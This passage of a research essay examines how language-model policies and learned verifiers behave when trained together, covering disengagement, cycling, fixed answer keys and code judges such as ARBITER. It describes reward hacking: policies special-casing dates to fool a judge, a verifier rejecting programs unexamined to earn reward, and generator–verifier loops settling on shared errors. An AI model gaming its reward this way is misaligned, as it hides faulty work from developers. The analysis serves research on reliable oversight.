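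Researchers in competitive coevolution, which breeds solutions and tests against each other, call this disengagement. In 1990 Danny Hillis bred sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps, together with lists that were hard for them to sort. The changing lists kept the networks from settling on designs that handled only easy cases. But if every network fails equally on the lists, selection can no longer favor the better networks. One remedy is to give a test more credit for defeating some solutions than for defeating all of them, much as Absolute Zero rewards tasks that the solver sometimes gets right.

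A disengaged verifier may be right about every attempt, unlike CoVerRL's rival, which collapsed into rejecting everything and became useless. Developers can use a disengaged verifier's verdicts to decide what to release, but they need partial credit or easier tasks if they want to train on them.

### Going round in circles

A policy and its verifier can also cycle, like the rock-paper-scissors player that learns only to beat its previous version. In a simple example, one player adjusts x to make the product xy smaller, and the other adjusts y to make it larger. If both follow the slope continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. Then x² + y² stays constant, so the players circle the balance point x = y = 0 without getting closer to it. If they take simultaneous steps of size s, x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + s² with each step, so they spiral outwards.

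A learned judge could do the same with the date library. The policy special-cases January, and the trainer updates the judge to reject that. The policy then switches to a special case for leap years. Because the judge now trains only on leap-year patches, it gradually stops rejecting the January special case, and the policy can get rewarded for it again.

Test suites are less prone to this because engineers can add new tests and keep the old ones. A patch that fails today will still fail after they add more. But false rejections also accumulate, so a suite that keeps every test can eventually reject nearly every patch. If each new test wrongly rejects 1% of correct patches, independently of the others, only 37% of correct patches pass after 100 additions.

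Replaying old examples, as Dash and colleagues do, should help a learned judge retain what it has learned. The joint-training runs provide little evidence about whether cycling is a practical problem for language models, partly because they were short. V1 trained for 150 steps and CoVerRL for fewer than 250. A direct test would save the hacks from each stage of a long run and check whether later verifiers still reject them.

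### Where the fixed standard went

Cooper's reward model changes at every step, but the answer key and Math-Verify, which determine which answers count as correct, stay fixed. Cooper uses this fixed standard to train the reward model that scores the attempts, rather than to score them directly.

This makes Cooper weak evidence for the claim that no fixed reward function lasts. If the answer key captures what people want, training directly against it could keep working too, as long as new problems arrive. If the key misses something, the updated verifier learns from labels that miss it too. Cooper can use an attempt that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning as an example of a correct answer. Likewise, if the labels for date patches come from tests that cover only January, a patch with a special case for January counts as correct, and each update teaches the verifier to approve it.

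Using the standard to train the verifier instead of scoring the policy directly is still worthwhile when applying it to every attempt is impractical. Experts can't grade five million patches, but they might label a few thousand, and a learned verifier can extend their judgments to the rest. Updating the verifier keeps it accurate on the kind of patch the policy now writes. Cooper's answer key was practical to use on every attempt, which may be why using it directly worked almost as well.

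A learned verifier can also correct some mistakes in the standard it learns from. Cooper's reward model got 89.4% of verdicts right on a test where Math-Verify got 79.9%. The model was initially trained only on examples where Math-Verify and a language model agreed, yet it handled unfamiliar formats better than Math-Verify does. A verifier can learn to avoid errors in its labels that don't fit the general pattern, but it is much less likely to learn a requirement that every label leaves out.

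Developers could also update the standard, but then they need something to guide the update. Ultimately, that guidance comes either from a standard that stays fixed or from people who keep deciding what they want. The second possibility fits the Qwen team's view that people discover their intent as they go. It also means that the verifier and generator don't co-evolve by themselves, because the new information comes from people.

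A generator and verifier trained together with no outside standard can settle on any answer they agree on. If the generator always gives 3 March as the date one month after 31 January, and the verifier always accepts it, the reward is at its maximum and nothing inside the loop reveals the error. CoVerRL's gains show that such a system can improve for hundreds of steps before any drift becomes a problem, if it drifts at all, but those gains depended on a starting model whose most common answer was usually right. On work where a model's most common approach is usually wrong in the same way, the same loop would strengthen the mistake.

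### What exists for coding agents

Running code partly solves this problem, because a program's behaviour doesn't depend on any model's judgment. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER, a judge for competitive programming. It reads a problem and a program, runs its own experiments, and either accepts the program or produces an input that should make it fail.

A correct rejection alone earns only 0.05 of a possible 1. Code that generates an input earns another 0.05 if it runs, a legal input earns 0.10, an input that breaks the program earns 0.75, and naming the right type of failure earns the last 0.05. The team chose this scheme after a run that rewarded only the verdict. Because 85% of the training programs in that run were faulty, the model could do well by rejecting programs without examining them. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate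 programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and its tool uses per program fell from about five to fewer than one.

With the full reward, the share of faulty programs for which ARBITER could find a counterexample rose from 40.6% to 62.7%, and its accuracy on a mixed set of right and wrong programs rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. The reward includes a bonus for valid counterexamples that overrule the official tests. These cases are rare, but they show that ARBITER can sometimes judge a program more accurately than the tests that helped train it. A counterexample proves that a program is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is right.

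ARBITER was trained on 20,000 programs, separately from the models that wrote them. Checking its counterexamples also requires a reference solution, which much ordinary software doesn't have.

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, also used contest problems with tests. They trained verifiers on 50,000 lists of programs by weaker models and tested them partly on programs by stronger ones. Their full method included "on-policy" training, in which the verifier learns from its own fresh verdicts. For verifiers with 14 billion parameters, a method without this training performed comparably using less than a fifth of the compute, though the full method was still worth using for peak performance on stronger models' programs. The programs didn't change during training, so the result doesn't show whether a verifier needs fresh attempts from an improving generator.

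V1's test closest to ordinary software work used 300 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and then chose one. Comparing patches in pairs solved 33.3% of the issues, scoring them separately solved 28.3%, and taking the first patch solved 26.3%. When scoring patches separately, the model often gives many of them full marks, and a direct comparison can still distinguish between them. The test involved no additional training of Gemini, so it is evidence for comparing patches but not for training the generator and verifier together.

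All three projects relied on tests or reference solutions for their labels or results. The Qwen team did update its monitor without an answer key for shortcuts while a coding agent trained on real repositories, but there was no run with a frozen monitor for comparison, so the benefit of updating is unknown. It is therefore still an open question whether joint training can keep a verifier useful on software work without known answers.
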